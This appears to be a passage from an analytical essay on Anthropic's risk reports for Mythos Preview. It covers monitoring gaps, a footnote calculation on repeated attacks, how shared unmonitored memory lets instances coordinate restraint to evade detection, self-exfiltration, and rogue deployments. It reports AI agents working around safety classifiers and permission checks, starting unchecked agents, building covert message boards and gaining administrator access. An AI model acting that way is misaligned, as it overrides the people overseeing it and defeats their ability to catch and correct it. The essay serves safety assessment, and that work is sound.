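| The model plans and hides poorly | Mythos Preview is not usually careful or strategic enough to exploit unmonitored planning | More capable models may be |

In April, Anthropic considered spread through the open internet unlikely, partly because few customers had access to Mythos Preview. That reason would not apply to a model on general release. Anthropic's argument gives even less reassurance about the note in Mallen's AI welfare example, which sits in a memory bank that people cannot read.

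### From an alarm to a response

Even a readable note helps only if it reaches someone who understands its importance. In April, Anthropic's main automated monitoring covered only a minority of agents' work in sandboxes. It excluded reinforcement learning, which had separate monitors, and most evaluations. Anthropic kept logs of all reinforcement learning and most evaluations, so staff could search them later. But OpenAI's agents built their message board during this kind of work, and a later search would not have stopped them in time.

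Where the monitoring applied, it often worked well. Two versions of one monitor caught between 89% and 97% of attempts at harmful side tasks in SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. A second stage discarded 95% of that monitor's alarms and left about 30 summaries a week for a researcher to read. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts from a red-team exercise into a day of ordinary traffic, the second stage forwarded four of them.

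The first stage flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a cluster, but the system did not pass them on. The second stage probably filtered them out because it concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. thezvi finds a similar weakness in the figures from August. The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the real problems. A note that gradually changes other instances' aims might look even less urgent than a mass deletion.

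When Anthropic's staff learn of strange behaviour, they discuss it in the company's chat and decide how much effort to spend on it. Anthropic says they are less likely to investigate a failure that is rare and has no clear path to a major incident. An aim that has only begun to spread could easily fit that description. People do most of this work, partly in person, so a model would struggle to interfere with it unnoticed. But Anthropic had not evaluated how well its investigations identify a misaligned model or find an effective remedy.

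The closest real test of Anthropic's prediction took place at OpenAI, under different safeguards. Some staff there saw signs of the agents' first message board, as Anthropic's argument implies they would, but nobody understood those signs well enough to prevent a second board. Anthropic's shared notebook fits the prediction better, since someone read it after three days. Discovery within days is therefore plausible, but a developer also needs whoever makes the discovery to recognise what it means.

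### The calculation in footnote 13

If the monitors miss one attack, they may catch the next. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would probably attack several times if it attacked at all, and supports this with a calculation in a footnote. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is

P(Y = 1) = n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

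where Y is the number of attacks. A single attack is the difficult case for a developer, because staff have only one chance to catch it. Its probability is highest when p is 1/n, which means one attack on average. Substituting 1/n for p gives

P(Y = 1) = (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

With three opportunities this is (2/3)², or about 44%. With ten it is about 39%, and as n grows it approaches 1/e, or about 37%. The chance of either no attacks or several is whatever remains:

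P(Y = 0 or Y > 1) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^(n − 1)

The chance of either no attack or more than one is about 56% with three opportunities and 63% with a large number. Anthropic's printed formula omits the "1 −" at the beginning, so it gives the chance of exactly one attack, but the percentages printed beside it are correct.

A larger problem is that the 63% includes the cases in which the model never attacks. If the model has many opportunities and attacks once on average, there is a 37% chance of no attack, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. A model that attacks at all therefore stops at one attack about 58% of the time, whereas Anthropic wanted to show that one attack would probably lead to another.

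The result depends on how often the model attacks on average. For a large number of independent opportunities, the chances are:

| Average number of attacks | None | Exactly one | Two or more | Chance of a second attack if there is a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

After a first attack, a second is more likely than not only if the average number of attacks exceeds about 1.26. Anthropic adds that a model probably would not tune its attack rate perfectly, which makes exactly one attack less likely overall. But if the rate is too low, any attack that happens will nearly always be the only one. The argument is therefore good for a model that attacks often but weak for one that aims to attack very rarely.

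### How shared memory changes the odds

Every figure in that table depends on the assumption that one instance's decision does not affect another's. Anthropic calls the decisions "roughly independent" for the most common risks, but makes an exception for an attack that changes the model's weights or prompts in a way that discourages further attacks.

An unmonitored memory could have the same effect with much less access. An instance that had attacked could leave a note recording the attack, and later instances with the same aim could then hold back. Suppose that without communication the instances would make five attacks on average. The chance of exactly one attack would be about 3%. If every instance checked the shared notes and held back after the first attack, that chance would rise to about 99%, and the only other possible outcome would be no attack at all.

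If staff had a 50% chance of catching each attack, they would catch at least one about 92% of the time without the memory, but only about 50% of the time with it. This is because the model would give staff fewer chances to catch an attack, not because it would be better at hiding any particular one.

Shared memory could also make discovery easier. Notes might encourage many instances to attack at once, much as messages on OpenAI's board recruited hundreds of agents. Even without notes, copies of the same model may react alike to the same opportunity, so a developer might see either no attacks or many. The calculation errs in the dangerous direction only if instances use the memory to show restraint, and the agents that Das and colleagues tested were not very good at that.

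Unmonitored memory would also weaken another part of Anthropic's case. The company says its mitigations rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity", because models usually don't know how the monitoring works or where it is weak. It concedes that Mythos Preview would be more dangerous if its training data had been poisoned with detailed instructions for an attack, though it thinks people or earlier Claude models are very unlikely to have done this. But instances with an unmonitored memory could collect some of the same information as they worked, without anyone tampering with the training data.

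### The case for the limit on access

Anthropic's protections for its model weights include a requirement that a second employee approve access requests, and limits on outgoing data that make moving a file of several terabytes slow and conspicuous. The company designed these protections to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

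The distinction between insiders and outsiders is hard to apply to a model, because Mythos Preview occasionally gets relatively sensitive access inside the company. Newer models are also much better at hacking. Anthropic was still using the same security standard in August, according to thezvi.

The company rates both its monitoring and its security measures as weak protection against self-exfiltration. It relies more on two other reasons to argue that the risk is small, and has moderate confidence in both. It sees no sign that Mythos Preview has hidden goals that would lead it to try to escape, and it thinks an escaped copy would have little potential to cause major or irreversible harm.

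Anthropic suggests that the benefit of catching a model in the act might outweigh the damage from a successful escape. This might be reasonable for a model that cannot support itself for long outside the company. thezvi doubts that it would hold for the more capable Model 2, and sees no reason to assume that its escape would not be quite bad.

The ratings are even less reassuring for a persistent rogue deployment inside the company:

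| Reason for reassurance | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to want to start one | Weak |
| The model is unlikely to use one for harm | Moderate |
| Monitoring would probably catch an attempt | Weak |
| Staff would notice the use of computing power | Weak |

Anthropic points out that chips are so valuable that many employees might investigate unexplained use. This would be a good defence against the deployment Greenblatt imagines, which takes a quarter of a company's computing power, but a much weaker one against a deployment that uses ten chips for an hour. Anthropic calls a deployment persistent if it lasts more than a few days, and covers shorter ones under targeted sabotage of safety research.

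A model might start a rogue deployment without wanting power. Anthropic finds it at least somewhat plausible that Mythos Preview would do this to get around a permission or usage limit that blocked its task. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports smaller steps in that direction. Internal monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with those checks switched off.

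These cases made up less than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic monitored. Even at that low rate, there could be up to 100 cases in a million completions, and a single case may be enough to start a rogue deployment.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic first made a case of this kind in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by that summer and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". They published the assessment with an internal review and an independent review by METR. Anthropic (2025) found the evidence about Claude Opus 4 strongly reassuring about harms that would require long, reliable and well-hidden work, but less reassuring about harms that could result from a single action.

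That first assessment took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. According to a summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. Even at that stage, the developer could not base its case on the models being too weak to do harm.

The reports became regular partly because Anthropic found it harder to show that its models were below a threshold in its safety policy. If a model could automate enough AI research, the policy required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report in February anyway because the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. Later that month, a new version of the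 policy introduced risk reports that cover all the company's models.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 and its company-wide report from February both rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Both also contain a section on constraints on the spread of plans and context-dependent misalignment, so that line of argument is older than Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic admitted that its case against misalignment that appears only in certain situations was weaker than its case against consistent misalignment, which was already a warning about rare aims that tests might miss.

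By April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned release so far but thought it carried more risk than earlier models, because it was more capable and worked more independently. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think these errors created a significant danger at Mythos Preview's level of ability, but said the same standard of care would be inadequate for much more capable models.

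The next company-wide report appeared on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

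According to thezvi, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" partly because it had become less certain of its own reasoning, though it believed its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi would have been inclined to say "medium", and notes that these terms have no strict definitions. This makes it hard to tell how much more likely Anthropic thought a catastrophe had become.

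The August case claims that models lack strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It still argues that a model trying to do serious harm would get caught at least once. thezvi objects that a dangerous form of misalignment may look the same as the milder misbehaviour that staff already detect and tolerate. If so, staff might not investigate the more serious problem even after an alarm.

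The cybersecurity incidents give good reason to doubt that staff would notice a first attempt. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that an incident in April had gone undetected for about three months.

Anthropic stresses that each incident involved a single instance, so the incidents did not test the claim that staff would notice material spreading to hundreds of instances. But they did show that severe misbehaviour in one session could stay hidden for months, at least in evaluations. This failure of detection matters even though no aim was spreading between instances, because Anthropic's argument about spread relies on catching early attempts.

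### What Mallen would change

Mallen agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk in April and thought most of its analysis of spread was good. Mallen's main complaint in the piece for Redwood Research was that the analysis seemed ad hoc and had not influenced Anthropic's overall conclusions. Mallen writes that no later section refers to it.

This is slightly too strong, because Anthropic refers back to the analysis once, when it discusses targeted sabotage of safety research. It argues there that instances would struggle to coordinate such sabotage. This argument is part of a reason for reassurance that Anthropic rates as weak. But Mallen is right that the analysis plays no visible part in the overall assessments of alignment and risk.

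The first of Mallen's two proposals is to treat the spread of misalignment during use as a separate route to harm. The nearest existing category is a persistent rogue deployment, but a misaligned aim could also spread through ordinary notes or code without one. Anthropic had not adopted this proposal by August. The eight routes it considered then, as listed by thezvi, included sabotage at other AI developers and in governments, but none covered the spread of misalignment.

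Anthropic could reply that a separate route is unnecessary because it intends its categories to cover the steps that lead to serious harm. An aim that spread would still have to cause harm through one of those steps, such as corrupting training data. This is a fair answer, but it does not address Mallen's second proposal.

The second proposal is to discuss how stable a model's motivations remain during deployment. Mallen thinks Anthropic implicitly assumes that a model's motivations on the first day will be representative of its later ones. If that assumption is wrong, the company could underestimate the chance of harm by every route it lists. Listing more routes would not fix this, because the error would be in the estimate of how likely instances are to attempt any of them.

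### What other developers have published

Mallen also compared Anthropic's April report with documents from four other developers:

| Developer and document | Overall analysis of the risk of losing control | Spread of misalignment during use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview risk report | Yes | Discussed |
| Meta, Muse Spark safety and preparedness report | Yes | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 system card | No, but it includes relevant evidence, for example on monitoring | Not discussed |
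| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 system card | No substantive analysis | Not discussed, though a separate paper raises related concerns about "goal drift" |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 model card | No substantive analysis | Not discussed |

A company may have considered the problem internally without publishing an argument. System cards, unlike risk reports, are also meant mainly to describe one model's abilities and test results. But outsiders cannot check unpublished reasoning. xAI's omission is the most surprising, because Mallen's example of a trait that spread during use is Grok's "MechaHitler" period.

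All of these documents describe models that predate the summer's incidents. OpenAI has since analysed such spread in its account of the attack on Hugging Face, but only to explain what had already happened. An assessment of a new model would also have to estimate how likely this is to happen again.

METR, an organisation outside the companies, concluded in early 2026 that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust. METR's tester kept notes that nobody monitored, and these notes mattered to the result. METR's conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk, but it also means that the limit on access depended partly on agents being unable to sustain the deployments they could start.

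A METR staff member also looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe as those the company already knew about. thezvi at first took this as good news, then recognised that the company had been running its monitoring with known weaknesses worse than the new ones.

### What would count as failure

Anthropic expects to repeat its analysis for any new training run that could plausibly change the result. Mallen's second proposal implies that evidence from a model already in use should also be able to change the result, even if its weights stay the same.

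The limit on access is meant to hold at all times, so a single clear breach would show that it had failed. Such a breach could be an instance that had run for days without monitoring, a copy of the weights on an outside machine, or an agent that had given itself the power to manage permissions. Unexplained gaps in the logs or records of computing use would be weaker evidence, because an ordinary fault could also cause them. By this standard, the limit failed at OpenAI when agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster, although they did not control the servers that ran the models.

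If a later instance pursued an aim outside its assignment, and stopped when staff removed the text that an earlier instance had left, that would be strong evidence that the limit on memory had failed. A single bad note would be much weaker evidence, since the next instance might ignore or report it. A developer could test for such a failure by giving the same task to two copies of a model, one with the accumulated memory and one without. It could also repeat its alignment tests after several months of use, with the real memory loaded. If the results were worse and the weights had not changed, the memory would be the first thing to suspect.

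Anthropic's prediction about discovery can be tested directly. Staff could put a harmless but peculiar instruction in notes that many agents share, then count how many instances act on it before anyone outside the test reports it. If the instruction reached hundreds of instances over a few days and nobody noticed, the central step in the April argument would be wrong for that channel. A quick report would be reassuring about readable text, but not about memory that people cannot read.

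In August, Anthropic described a goal of gathering logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. thezvi thinks the company is not close to completing this and the related safeguards it has planned. Until it does, a month without reports will be weak evidence that no aim has spread, because one may have spread where nobody is monitoring.
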